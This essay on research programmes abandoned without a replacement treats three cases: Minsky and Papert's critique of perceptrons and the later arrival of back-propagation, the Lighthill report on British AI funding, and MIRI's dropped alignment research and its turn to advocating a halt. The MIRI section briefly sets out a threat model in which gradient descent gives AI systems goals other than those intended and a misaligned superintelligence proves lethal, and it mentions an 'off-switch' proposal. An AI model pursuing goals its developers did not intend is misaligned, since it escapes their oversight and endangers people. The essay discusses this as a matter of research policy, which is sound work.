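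Minsky and Papert gave a short proof for the case in which each unit sees only a small patch of the picture. Their test figures can be drawn as three long horizontal bars, one above another. At each end, a short vertical stroke joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. If both strokes go up, the bottom bar is separate and the figure is in two pieces. If both go down, the top bar is separate and there are again two pieces. If one goes up and the other down, all three bars form one piece.

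When both strokes are up, the figure is in two pieces, so the perceptron's total must not exceed the threshold. Moving either stroke down alone joins the pieces, so either move must push the total over the threshold. No unit takes input from both ends, so moving both strokes down adds both increases. The total is then even higher, and the perceptron classifies the figure as one piece when it is two. This is exclusive-or again, with the positions of the strokes as the inputs.

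The book also examined storage and training time, which the convergence theorem leaves out. For some tasks, the largest weight must be so much bigger than the smallest that no simple device of the time could store both. For others, training time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the grid. Minsky and Papert pointed out that a guarantee of eventual success means little, since a machine that tried every setting in turn would also succeed eventually.

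Minsky and Papert's proofs were about the simple perceptron, and they made only a few remarks about networks with several layers of adjustable weights. They saw no reason to expect the simple perceptron's attractive properties to carry over to these networks, and they reported an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". In the same sentence, they called finding out whether this judgement was correct an important research problem.

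Readers did not always distinguish the two, and the book did little to help them. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, conceded that people had read it as proof that neural networks were finished, when it had shown "something much less than this". He also conceded that it had misleadingly suggested that single-layer networks were central to the subject. David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, had complained of this in a 1970 review. He saw the simple perceptron as a temporary step that the critics had mistaken for the finished design. He added that people can't see at a glance whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd or even, so a model of human perception need not be able to either. This is a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of the brain, but a poor defence of it as a practical machine.

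### Who left, and when

Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and found that two of the three main American groups had left neural network research before *Perceptrons* appeared. Yet in the popular story, the book killed the field. A 1988 account that Olazaran quotes describes an almost total shift of funding away from neural networks after Minsky and Papert published the limitations of perceptrons.

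Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had a training rule for single-layer networks that worked very well. His procedure for networks with two adjustable layers succeeded in small experiments, but he could not turn it into a general rule. He told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". By about 1965 he was applying the single-layer rule to antennas that learned to filter out a jamming signal, and he stopped working on neural networks. Engineers later used the same rule to cancel echoes on telephone lines.

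Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money and ideas at about the same time. Nils Nilsson, one of its members, wrote in 1965 that no efficient rule existed for training all the layers of a network together. The group hired one of Minsky's former students to teach its members the programming language of the rival approach. It then spent well over a year persuading ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, to fund a mobile robot.

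Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons. In 1962 he had listed fifteen open problems for them, including how to train the earlier layers and how to separate a figure from its background. In his last years he was building Tobermory, a machine meant to see, hear and speak. He died in a boating accident in 1971.

These dates show that the book cannot have driven Widrow or Rosen's group away, though its arguments may have had some influence earlier. Minsky had been making them at conferences since the late 1950s, and the researchers Olazaran interviewed confirmed that the arguments had an effect by the mid-1960s.

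Funding also played a part. The critics' own approach, symbolic AI, tried to produce intelligence with programs that manipulate symbols according to rules. ARPA supported it and could give a project hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research put his office's funds at about $40,000 to $50,000, and said that Rosenblatt never attracted ARPA's kind of money because he was not promising large practical results. Papert admitted that he and Minsky wrote the book partly because they believed funding and effort were being wasted on neural networks. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) attributes the official interpretation, that the whole neural-network approach had to be abandoned, to the rise of symbolic AI, which had its own funding and authority and needed to establish itself as legitimate.

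Olazaran's evidence shows that the theorems did not end the field by themselves. People left because they had failed for years to solve a problem while another approach had money and seemed to be making progress. Olazaran belongs to a school of sociology that holds that evidence alone never settles a scientific dispute, and he even denies that the critics' case was intrinsically superior. His interviews do not fully support that denial. Widrow and Nilsson both said that they had been stuck on a technical problem, and they would have been stuck on it whoever funded them.

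### What the critics had to offer

Whether Minsky and Papert had an alternative depends on the goal. If the goal was to build an intelligent machine, they had an alternative and were working on it. They showed that a simple program on an ordinary computer could check whether a figure was in one piece, using very little memory. Their 1972 *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* described the wider research programme, which covered their laboratory's work on vision, language and other problems of intelligence.

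Minsky and Papert could offer only advice to anyone who wanted a network that learned from examples. They said they were not against learning machines, but thought that a machine could learn quickly only if its designers had built in a good deal of structure suited to the task. This advice did not help researchers who wanted to know how to train a second layer.

Symbolic AI made the critique more persuasive than the theorems alone could have, because it gave researchers who abandoned neural networks another approach to pursue. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, counted the "absence of specific competing hypotheses" about how intelligence might work as evidence for their approach. This is a version of the no-alternatives argument, but it fails Dawid and colleagues' condition that people must have searched long and hard for alternatives. By 1976 researchers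 at the main centres of AI had mostly stopped exploring neural networks, partly because their leaders had advised against it.

### Those who stayed, and back-propagation

A few researchers continued to work on neural networks through the 1970s, among them Stephen Grossberg and James Anderson in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen and Geoffrey Hinton in Europe, and Shun-ichi Amari and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. Much of this research was closer to psychology and neuroscience than to AI, and people in those fields judged it by different standards than AI researchers did.

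A usable training method nearly entered the field in the early 1970s. Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, had worked out how to calculate each weight's effect on a layered network's final error. By his own account, he took the idea to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 as a way around the book's conclusions, and Minsky told him it was not promising. Minsky, who also remembered the idea, told Olazaran that it needed something like 100,000 repetitions, could not learn anything difficult, and would probably get stuck at a wrong setting that no small change could improve. Werbos's 1974 thesis applied the method to political forecasting instead.

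Essentially the same method spread in the 1980s under the name back-propagation. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published it in 1986, after at least two others had independently found similar techniques. It solves the problem that had stopped Widrow, which was how to work out how much each hidden unit contributed to a wrong answer.

The older networks used units that switched abruptly from 0 to 1 at the threshold. With such a unit, a slight change in a weight usually changes nothing at all, so the trainer gets no hint of which way to move it. Rumelhart and colleagues used units whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If unit k in the output layer produces oₖ and should have produced tₖ, its error signal is

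δₖ = oₖ(1 − oₖ)(tₖ − oₖ).

The factor oₖ(1 − oₖ) reflects how steeply the unit responds at that point. The network then sends these signals backwards. A hidden unit j, connected to each output unit k by a weight wₖⱼ, receives

δⱼ = oⱼ(1 − oⱼ) × the sum over k of δₖwₖⱼ.

A hidden unit's error signal depends on how wrong each output was and how strongly the unit influenced that output. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error signal of the unit it leads to and the activity of the unit it comes from. Repeating these steps gradually reduces the total error.

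Rosenblatt proposed sending errors backwards in 1962, and even called the procedure "back-propagating", but he had no smooth units and no theory of how it would perform. To solve the problem, researchers had to give up the abrupt threshold, an assumption that hardly anyone had questioned, much as Maxwell's difficulty with gases turned out to lie in the mechanics he took for granted. They also had to accept a rule without the guarantee that the single-layer rule had, which researchers in the 1960s had wanted to keep. Minsky was right that back-propagation can get stuck, but it turned out to work well enough, often enough, to be extremely useful.

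Papert was unimpressed by an early network that learned exclusive-or, noting that it had needed 2,232 presentations to master four cases. He and Minsky warned that networks that could solve toy problems would do poorly on realistic ones. The worry was reasonable in 1988 but proved badly wrong, since layered networks trained by back-propagation are now the basis of all the leading AI models.

### The objection as it stood in 1969

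Minsky and Papert were right about single-layer perceptrons, and their results still hold. They were also right that small demonstrations are weak evidence about large machines unless someone works out how the required resources grow. *Perceptrons* gave funders good reason to refuse to pay for a bigger perceptron of the same kind, and a customer would have been foolish to rely on one to tell whether a shape was connected.

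The theorems did not cover multilayer networks. The best evidence against those networks was that several able groups had spent years looking for a training method without success. That was a good reason to think the problem was hard, and it was reasonable for Widrow to prefer working on antennas, which did work. But if nearly every researcher makes the same sensible decision to leave, a field can end up with too few people.

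Researchers in 1969 had reason to keep a small effort alive without knowing that the field would revive in 1986. The case for doing so should not rest on that revival, because people remember the abandoned fields that revived and forget the rest. Researchers already knew that suitable weights existed for any logical function, given enough hidden units, but they lacked a way to find them. Widrow's procedure had worked on a small scale, and Rosenblatt had sketched the idea of sending errors backwards. The critics themselves had called the question important. At the Office of Naval Research's rates, a decade of one small project would have cost about half a million dollars, an amount ARPA could give to a single project.

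There were also reasons to stop funding the work. Denicoff believed that any programme makes 80 or 90 per cent of its progress within a few years, and said he had lost count of the researchers who were sure they needed only one more year. A funder who agreed to every such extension would have had no money left for new work. Computers were also slow and expensive, and Minsky thought this might have ruled the method out in 1970. Papert disagreed, writing that the demonstrations of the 1980s ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". He was arguing that intellectual fashion had revived the field more than any technical advance, but if he was right about the computers, a small project could also have afforded the decisive experiments.

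On balance, a small grant for multilayer research would have been reasonable, though success was not guaranteed. In Lakatos's terms, the single-layer programme was degenerating, while the multilayer one had barely any record. A funder worried about paying for it indefinitely could have attached a test that researchers already understood. They would train a network with hidden units to compute exclusive-or, then odd-or-even on three inputs, four and so on, and record how fast the training time grew. After a few years, she would have learned more about multilayer networks from these results than from the critics' intuition.

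## The Lighthill report: a funder acts on an outsider's review

In Britain a few years later, a funder commissioned a critique from an outsider. The Science Research Council, the main funder of scientific research at British universities, was receiving more and more applications for work on AI. In September 1971 its chairman, Brian Flowers, wrote to James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who was known for his work on fluid flow and had never worked on AI. Lighthill's report, *Artificial Intelligence* (1972), gave the council a lay person's view after two months of reading, conversation and letters. He charged £491.40 for 39 days' work, according to a bill Agar found in the archives (*What is science for*, 2020). In the usual account, given by Bushell (2025) in *Brain boxes*, the report's effect was "seismic" and money for basic AI research in Britain soon dried up.

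### Why the council wanted an outsider

Edinburgh was one of the few places in the world with a large AI group, but its founders did not get on. Donald Michie wanted to discover design principles for intelligent robots. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist, and Richard Gregory, a psychologist, had joined him from Cambridge in 1967, but they mainly wanted to use computer models to understand the mind. They also quarrelled over administration and access to computers. Gregory left in 1970, and the university tried to keep the peace by giving each group its own department, but this failed. Howe (2007), who had taken over Gregory's group, recalls in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* that the council asked for the review because it had heard about the discord.

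Money was another reason for seeking an outside review. Edinburgh wanted a PDP-10, an expensive American computer that most American AI researchers used. According to Bushell, the council worried about the cost of such machines and whether British AI was delivering what its researchers had promised. A funder has good reason to consult an outsider when its experts are quarrelling and asking for expensive equipment.

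But Lighthill was not a neutral choice. Agar shows that the council gave him a preliminary steer, and that throughout his career he had held that the best research stays close to practical problems, a view likely to make him hard on research with no immediate use. He once delayed a paper on aerodynamic noise by sixteen months to rewrite it for designers of aircraft engines.

### Two useful fields and a bridge

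Lighthill divided AI into three kinds of work. The goal of advanced automation was to replace people at particular tasks, such as reading typed text or working out the structure of a chemical. In computer-based study of the central nervous system, researchers built models of the brain and behaviour to compare with experiments. He put a "bridge" category between them, which he also called building robots. He used "robot" for any device or program that mimics human abilities without doing a useful job, so the category included puzzle-solving programs as well as machines that stacked blocks. He thought the main reason to do this work was what it could contribute to the other two.

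Michie complained that the scheme was misleading, but Agar found that Michie had drawn a very similar one in a 1964 survey for the council. Michie's version showed the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other, and a question mark on the bridge between them.

Lighthill found respectable progress in automation and brain research, though less than people had hoped for, and very little in the work meant to bridge the two. After twenty-five years, the best chess programs played about as well as good county club players in England. Machines with a camera and a hand needed a great deal of computer time to tell simple objects apart. General problem-solving programs did badly on real problems, and the programs that succeeded relied on detailed human knowledge of a single subject.

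He blamed many of these failures on the combinatorial explosion, the very fast growth in the number of possibilities as a program has more things to combine. If a program has n choices at each step and plans r steps ahead, it faces nʳ possible sequences. The table shows how long it would take to check them all at a million sequences a second.

| Steps ahead | 3 choices per step | 10 choices per step | 20 choices per step |
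|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Under a thousandth of a second | 0.1 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 10 | 0.06 seconds | 2.8 hours | 4 months |
| 15 | 14 seconds | 32 years | 1 million years |

Faster computers help little. With ten choices per step, a machine a thousand times as fast can search only three steps further in the same time. Adding knowledge can also make the search longer. A program with information about twice as many objects may have twice as many choices at each step, which multiplies the work over ten steps by 1,024.

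The usual remedy is a heuristic, a rule of thumb for where to look first. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, gave the example of looking for a letter from the council in the file marked with the council's name. If a heuristic reduces the choices at each step from ten to three, a search of fifteen steps takes 14 seconds instead of 32 years, though the program may miss the best answer. Lighthill objected that people had to supply the heuristics separately for each subject, so the intelligence was theirs. He doubted that anyone in the twentieth century would build a general system that could learn to handle a large body of knowledge.

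### Where the money was supposed to go

Lighthill recommended that automation researchers work closely with control engineers, and brain modellers with psychologists and neurobiologists. Robot projects that helped either field would become part of that field, and he expected the rest to lose prestige and eventually funding.

Whether this was an alternative depends on what the bridge work was for. The council published four replies with the survey, in the volume now known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). In the first, Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, proposed that the B in Lighthill's scheme should stand for "basic" instead of "bridge". He wrote that the goal of basic research was to find the general principles that make intelligent behaviour possible in any animal or machine. John McCarthy, one of the leading American AI researchers,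 made the same complaint from Stanford in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He thought Lighthill's three categories had no place for the field's main scientific activity.

Lighthill praised a British automatic landing system that used conventional control engineering to land large aircraft, with a failure rate certified as below one in ten million. That system is the right choice for anyone who only wants to land aircraft at airports. But it followed radio signals to a straight, clear runway, and McCarthy pointed out that landing on an unprepared dirt strip, with potholes and perhaps cows, would require AI. Paying for more work on the British system would not have produced one that could land on the dirt strip.

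For anyone who wanted a general theory of intelligence, then, Lighthill's report was a critique without an alternative. With a limited budget, the council could reasonably prefer good automation to a theory that might never be found, but it would then have had to decide how much such a theory was worth. Lighthill's categories hid this decision, because the bridge work had no goal of its own under them.

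The categories also made it hard to give the bridge work any credit. Jackson's *Reply to Lam* gives the example of expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Once these are classed as automation, their success can't be used to defend mainstream AI. Lighthill counted DENDRAL, a program that inferred chemical structures, as a success for automation, but McCarthy thought it had always been distinctively AI. If every method is moved to another category as soon as it becomes useful, the original category will always seem to have produced nothing.

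### What the replies disputed and what they conceded

Sutherland and McCarthy answered that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and had developed heuristics because of it. This is true, but it only partly answers Lighthill, who had discussed heuristics at length. His stronger point was that programs could not find their own heuristics. Sutherland conceded that no solution to this was in sight, but added that nobody could guarantee success or prove it impossible. As with the perceptron, the mathematics ruled out one simple method, in this case exhaustive search, while Lighthill's judgment of other methods was a forecast.

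Needham largely agreed with Lighthill. He thought that many of the programming techniques that defenders of basic AI often credited to it were older than AI or had come from elsewhere. He accepted that at least one general theorem about heuristics existed but doubted that there were many more to find. He also thought AI was too mixed a collection of activities for a single policy. In his view, it would be disastrous either to refuse it all support or to give it privileged access to money.

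Longuet-Higgins also sided with Lighthill, against his own colleague Michie. He thought AI's main scientific value was in expressing theories of human thought precisely enough to run on a computer, and proposed the name "cognitive science" for such work. His only real criticism of Lighthill was that he cared too much about the brain's hardware and too little about its software. But Longuet-Higgins had some sympathy for Sutherland's idea of basic research, because problems such as combining many kinds of knowledge at once kept recurring in different areas.

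Michie compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of aerodynamics. Nobody would call building wind tunnels the link between aircraft design and the study of birds. He also attacked Lighthill's methods. The survey's long list of acknowledgements included McCarthy, Minsky and other leading Americans, but according to Michie, Lighthill had only read their papers and had not asked for their opinions. Michie estimated that the American effort was at least twenty times the size of the British one, so this was a serious omission.

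Two of the field's defenders, Sutherland and McCarthy, accepted much of the case against past work but still thought that basic research should continue. Sutherland thought that Britain had little first-class basic research, that much of it was seven years behind the Americans, and that spending £1 million at once would be a waste. He proposed sending young researchers to American laboratories, buying a PDP-10, and supporting any really capable individuals generously for five to seven years. McCarthy complained that many AI papers reported that a computer had done something new without explaining how, and he called the field "only moderately successful".

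### What happened to the money

Michie's robot project, FREDDY, lost its funding in February 1973, two months before Lighthill's survey appeared in print, which does not fit the story that the report's publication ended British AI. Michie (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, recalled that in June 1972 the council had published a review by its own computing committee, which recommended more support for machine intelligence. Lighthill's survey then circulated privately and, Michie says, never went to the full council for a decision. Michie was an interested party, but if he was right, the private version harmed British AI before most of the field could respond to it.

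The published survey contained no costed recommendations, so its text alone cannot explain the effect. Martin Lam, a former civil servant, suggested an explanation, also in *Lighthill 17 years on* (Lam 1990). He had sat on a research funding board and on a jury at about the same time. In both, well-meaning people who did not know what to think were grateful when somebody expressed a strong view, and the group soon adopted it. He thought Lighthill's survey had worked in the same way, especially on the many people who had never read it.

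According to Agar, the council had steered Lighthill, so his survey partly reflected doubts the council already had. Agar also cites the sociologist James Fleck, who found that other university departments resented AI for its publicity and light teaching duties. The same review might have done less harm to a field with more support.

British AI shrank but continued. In 1974 a university committee at Edinburgh recommended that AI research continue there in a single department, with a separate unit for Michie. Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex. *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024) counts only four academic staff in the department by 1979. During those years the department produced an influential version of the programming language Prolog, and Geoffrey Hinton, who later helped popularize back-propagation, wrote his Edinburgh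 doctoral thesis on computer vision under Longuet-Higgins. Other researchers left, and Michie believed that the most gifted were the most likely to find jobs abroad.

Lighthill thought his survey had done good. In a letter of November 1982, which Agar quotes, he claimed that the reorganisation after it, with Michie sidelined, had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish". The quality of the later work gives this some support, though the university could have settled its quarrel without a national loss of confidence in AI. In *Comments on Martin Lam's article* (Sparck Jones and Lam), Lam pointed out that nobody can say how British AI would have done without the survey, and added that in 1990 American AI companies were in a slump of their own.

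Britain restored AI funding in 1983 with the Alvey programme, mainly in response to Japan. The Japanese government's Fifth Generation project, an ambitious programme to build computers for AI, had alarmed other countries. Successful expert systems had also improved AI's reputation. Howe reports that the Edinburgh department grew from four academic staff to fifteen, and that Edinburgh's Prolog had strongly influenced the Japanese project. The small group that survived the cuts had therefore helped bring about their reversal. Alvey's officials still avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and used "intelligent knowledge-based systems" instead.

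### How the council decided

There is a good case for using an outsider. Lam asked who else could advise a government when the insiders are arguing for their own grants, and he had seen programmes evaluated by people who had taken money from them. But insiders can reach harsh verdicts too. In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that machine translation had produced little of use, and Michie noted that its members knew the subject well. With several reviewers, the council would have depended less on one man's preference for applied work. In *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, McCarthy (1990) recalled telling Lighthill in a televised debate that physicists had studied turbulence for a century without fully understanding it. Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence. This was his own field, so he was holding it to the same standard, but other researchers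 carried on and made considerable advances.

The council deserves credit for printing the replies, including Michie's attack on Lighthill, but they would have been more useful before FREDDY lost its funding. The published survey also left out everything Lighthill wrote about particular British projects, so outsiders could not check the judgements that mattered most to the council's decisions.

The council also did not say what would change its mind, though Lighthill's survey contained a prediction it could have tested. Terry Winograd of MIT had written a program that could hold a conversation in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. Lighthill admired it, but wrote that "one swallow does not make a summer" and predicted that the combinatorial explosion would defeat any attempt to extend it to a much wider subject. The council could have funded such an attempt and agreed to reconsider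 basic research if the computing time stayed manageable. It could also have set a date for another review whatever the result. The next major British initiative came about ten years later, and it owed more to Japanese competition than to any test of Lighthill's prediction.

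## MIRI: giving up a programme with nothing to replace it

Unlike Lighthill, who judged other people's research, the people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute judged a programme they had started themselves. In December 2020 they announced that it had mostly failed and that they had no plan to put in its place.

Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000, under another name, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. He came to think that greater intelligence would not make a machine good, and around 2003 the institute turned to the alignment problem. From 2013 it mainly researched agent foundations, the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. One result, logical induction, is a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

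MIRI wanted such results for what Nate Soares, then its executive director, called deconfusion, which means being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". It did not expect them to show directly how to build a safe AI. Yudkowsky compared the state of alignment to planning a moon landing before anyone had calculus or Newton's mechanics.

### The directions of 2017

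In its 2017 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) announced that it would explore new research directions while continuing with agent foundations. A year later, in *2018 Update* (2018), it explained these directions as a response to gradient descent. This method produces nearly all modern AI by repeatedly making small changes to a network's weights, so nobody designs what goes on inside the network.

Soares explained the danger by comparing gradient descent to evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who want other things and use birth control. Gradient descent might likewise produce a system whose goals differ from the ones its developers trained it for. He thought a general AI built on the principles of existing systems would be too opaque to align in practice, even if researchers made those systems much more robust.

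MIRI therefore looked for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" that would be as broadly useful as gradient descent but transparent from the start. Its researchers also tried to find parts of thinking that they could make fully understandable, and built software to test their intuitions about alignment. They did not try to compete with ordinary machine learning on speed or convenience, and Soares wrote that their algorithms were "not going to sort cat pictures from non-cat pictures anytime soon".

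He was nevertheless optimistic. Nobody involved expected the research to end soon, and some hoped it would offer a way to tackle all the basic problems of alignment. It could also use good engineers, whereas agent foundations needed a rare kind of mathematician. But he admitted that the evidence of progress was mostly abstract argument with few demonstrations, and MIRI had decided to keep the technical details private. Outsiders could not have applied Lakatos's test to the programme, because they could not see what it predicted.

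### The December 2020 statement

By the end of 2019, MIRI was reporting "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results. A year later, its strategy update (MIRI, 2020) published Soares's verdict that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the underlying theory was wrong.

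Other researchers need to know whether MIRI carried out a good idea badly or the theory was wrong, because only in the first case should another team try again. MIRI's secrecy made it impossible for anyone else to find out. Widrow's colleagues learned something about the problem from his failure to train a second layer, but other researchers learned little from MIRI's failure beyond the fact that two people who had believed in the project no longer did.

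MIRI stopped the programme partly because of a deadline, the arrival of the first AGI. Soares argued that if alignment work is going slowly enough, researchers are better off giving it up for something that has a real chance of being ready in time. His argument can be correct even though he had no alternative to name.

Suppose a programme has a 30 per cent chance of being sound but needs twenty more years, and there is a 10 per cent chance that nobody builds AGI before then. The programme then has a 3 per cent chance of succeeding in time. Suppose an open-ended search has only a 10 per cent chance of leading to a sound method but would have it ready in ten years, and there is a 50 per cent chance that nobody builds AGI before then. The search then has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in time. If there were no deadline, the programme would be the better choice because it is three times as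 likely to succeed, but with the deadline it is better to leave it for the search, even with no particular replacement in mind.

So the alternative to a research programme can be time spent looking for another one, provided that people really do look. Lakatos would have allowed Soares and Yudkowsky to carry on with a failing programme at their own risk, but he was not writing for people who expected to run out of time.

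Soares and many others at MIRI still had some hope in the theory and thought someone might rescue the project by finding out what had gone wrong. Some staff stayed on to try this. Others moved to different experiments, and some left MIRI because the work that suited them was ending. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter, partly because it already had enough money and partly because it had no settled plan to show donors.

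Work on agent foundations, the older line of research, continued. The same update described new work in it by Scott Garrabrant on how to divide a situation into an agent and its surroundings, and by Vanessa Kosoy on reasoning when the truth may not be among the possibilities considered. People who sometimes say that MIRI gave up on theory in 2020 are therefore wrong.

MIRI's objection to mainstream methods also survived. Until December 2020, its leaders could say that gradient descent was unsafe and that they were working on a replacement. Afterwards they could no longer claim to be working on one, but their case against gradient descent was as good as before, and the failure of their own project was no evidence that other people's would succeed. In the update, MIRI said its research leaders remained pessimistic about most of the proposals they had seen. Nine months later, Yudkowsky told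 the guests in the chat room that he wasn't sure what to try. He had recently given up the approach he had thought most promising.

### What the main funder doubted

MIRI's largest funder in these years, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had published its doubts about agent foundations in 2016, before the new directions existed. For its review, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to pick five noteworthy recent results. Four technical advisers took part, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, and eight outside academics assessed some of the papers. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, spent about a hundred hours trying to understand the agenda.

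The reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Their discussion suggested that a bright graduate student working without supervision might produce the equivalent of all five results in one to three years. Most advisers doubted that solving the agenda's problems was crucial for reducing the risk from AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years.

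MIRI had predicted that, without much more discussion than they had time for, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, the review could not distinguish a good programme from a bad one. But a bad programme would also have left the reviewers unimpressed, and Open Philanthropy said it could see no compelling alternative way to measure progress.

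Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. Instead it gave $500,000 for one year, still the largest grant MIRI had received (MIRI, 2016). Some of its reasons for giving the grant had little to do with the papers. MIRI had described the alignment problem in detail when hardly anyone else was thinking about it, and its staff had spent a lot of time on the review. Open Philanthropy also did not fully trust its own judgement. Few people were qualified to assess the work, and Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic of the advisers.

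The grant was a reasonable response to a criticism that might be mistaken. Open Philanthropy did have alternatives it preferred, namely research more closely tied to machine learning, but it also saw value in having a few people in the field who expected the standard approaches to fail. A comment quoted in *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* puts this in terms of a portfolio, arguing that MIRI's research relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring and so covered a possibility that would otherwise be neglected. This is a good argument for some funding, but a funder can't use it to decide how much.

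Open Philanthropy had said that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support beyond two or three years unless it saw a stronger case. Within about a year, it got one when an outstanding machine learning researcher reviewed logical induction very positively. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, Open Philanthropy explained that most of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but that it now saw a more solid case that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. A single enthusiast can justify such a bet, because the funder only needs a small chance of a large success. But almost any unusual project can find one enthusiast, so much depends on how good that person's judgement is.

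After that, Open Philanthropy published very little of its reasoning. It gave another $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, which brought its general support since 2016 to about $14.6 million. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* and in its description of the 2020 grant, it wrote only that it saw the pros and cons much as before and that a committee had set the amount. Each committee member proposed how to divide the budget among several organisations, and Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals. It admitted in *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* that it was not vetting these organisations as closely as it would like, and that individual donors sometimes assumed it had vetted them more thoroughly than it had.

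None of these grant pages assesses the directions that MIRI began in 2017. In April, when MIRI (2020) announced the last of the four grants, it expected Open Philanthropy to cover about 60 per cent of its budget for two years. Eight months later, MIRI's leaders gave up on the research they had been most excited about.

It would be unfair to call the money wasted, because the grants were for general support and MIRI could stop the programme without losing its income. If Open Philanthropy had tied the money to the 2017 directions, Soares and Yudkowsky would have had a strong reason to find them promising for two more years. But the same freedom let MIRI run a secret programme for over three years with funding based on a review of different work. A funder could keep the advantage and reduce the risk by asking one trusted outsider to read the secret results each year in confidence.

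### From research to a halt

MIRI's leaders spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better research plan and found none they wanted to commit the institute to. Then GPT-4 and the model behind ChatGPT proved more capable than some of them had expected, so the deadline seemed closer. Politicians and the public also took warnings about extinction more seriously than they had expected. In early 2024 MIRI made communication and policy its top priority. *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments to stop the most advanced AI development for a very long time.

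MIRI's leaders thought that policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but they chose it because every other plan they knew of looked worse.

MIRI ended its agent foundations programme that summer. In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) reported that Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave to work independently, because Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected significant results soon enough. Open Philanthropy's advisers had raised much the same doubt eight years earlier. MIRI had considered keeping the team as a separately funded group under its legal umbrella but decided against it. Abram Demski, one of the researchers, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for over a month, and that the discussions leading to the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

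MIRI's answer to "what would you do instead?" was now that nobody should build superintelligence, which is the null option applied to the whole world. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, sets out this position in some detail. It proposes that governments limit the scale of AI training, measured in total calculations, and prohibit certain research, while people keep the use of current, safe applications. As a more modest first step, MIRI (2024) asks governments and companies to build an "off-switch", meaning the ability to shut down advanced AI development if they later decide to.

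### The case for stopping

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) sets out MIRI's argument in steps. AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level. A superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, and current methods are very likely to give it the wrong ones. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. Strong enough government action could prevent this.

Someone who accepts the first four steps does not need a better alignment method to conclude that companies should not go ahead. The companies are about to rely on inadequate methods, and the lack of better ones makes this worse. A halt would also give every line of research more time, so nobody would have to guess which one will succeed.

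A lasting halt would also be a great loss. Soares wrote in 2018 that it would be a tragedy comparable to extinction if humanity never built AGI. MIRI wants the halt to end once someone has solved alignment, so its plan also depends on what people do during the halt.

Several readers raised this in comments on the June 2024 newsletter (MIRI, 2024) on the forum LessWrong. One was surprised that an institute asking for more time would drop research that could be done in that time. Another argued that the aim should be to maximise the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of progress on alignment, which makes a long delay with no progress worthless. A MIRI employee replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and was glad that agent foundations existed, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in that work to fund it.

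The critics had a point, because the reason for dropping slow research was the deadline, and a halt would remove the deadline. In the invented example, suppose there is a one in ten chance of a halt that lasts for decades. The chance of having twenty years rises from 10 to 19 per cent, and the chance of having ten years from 50 to 55 per cent. The slow programme now has a 5.7 per cent chance of being ready in time and the search 5.5 per cent, so the order has reversed. Anyone who takes a halt seriously should therefore value slow, basic research more than someone who does not. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people should instead use the time to find ways to make humans more intelligent, and leave alignment to the smarter humans. That may be wise, but making humans more intelligent is also an unsolved technical problem.

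### Whether a halt could work, and who disagrees

Even people who like the idea of a halt may doubt that governments will agree to one or keep to it. One of the LessWrong commenters expected that if the United States stopped, other countries would quietly recruit its researchers. He thought focusing entirely on a pause made sense only if it was nearly complete and had no end date. Limits on training are easier to enforce, because the largest runs need huge numbers of chips in buildings that are hard to hide. Limits on research are harder to check, since a few people can have an important idea anywhere.

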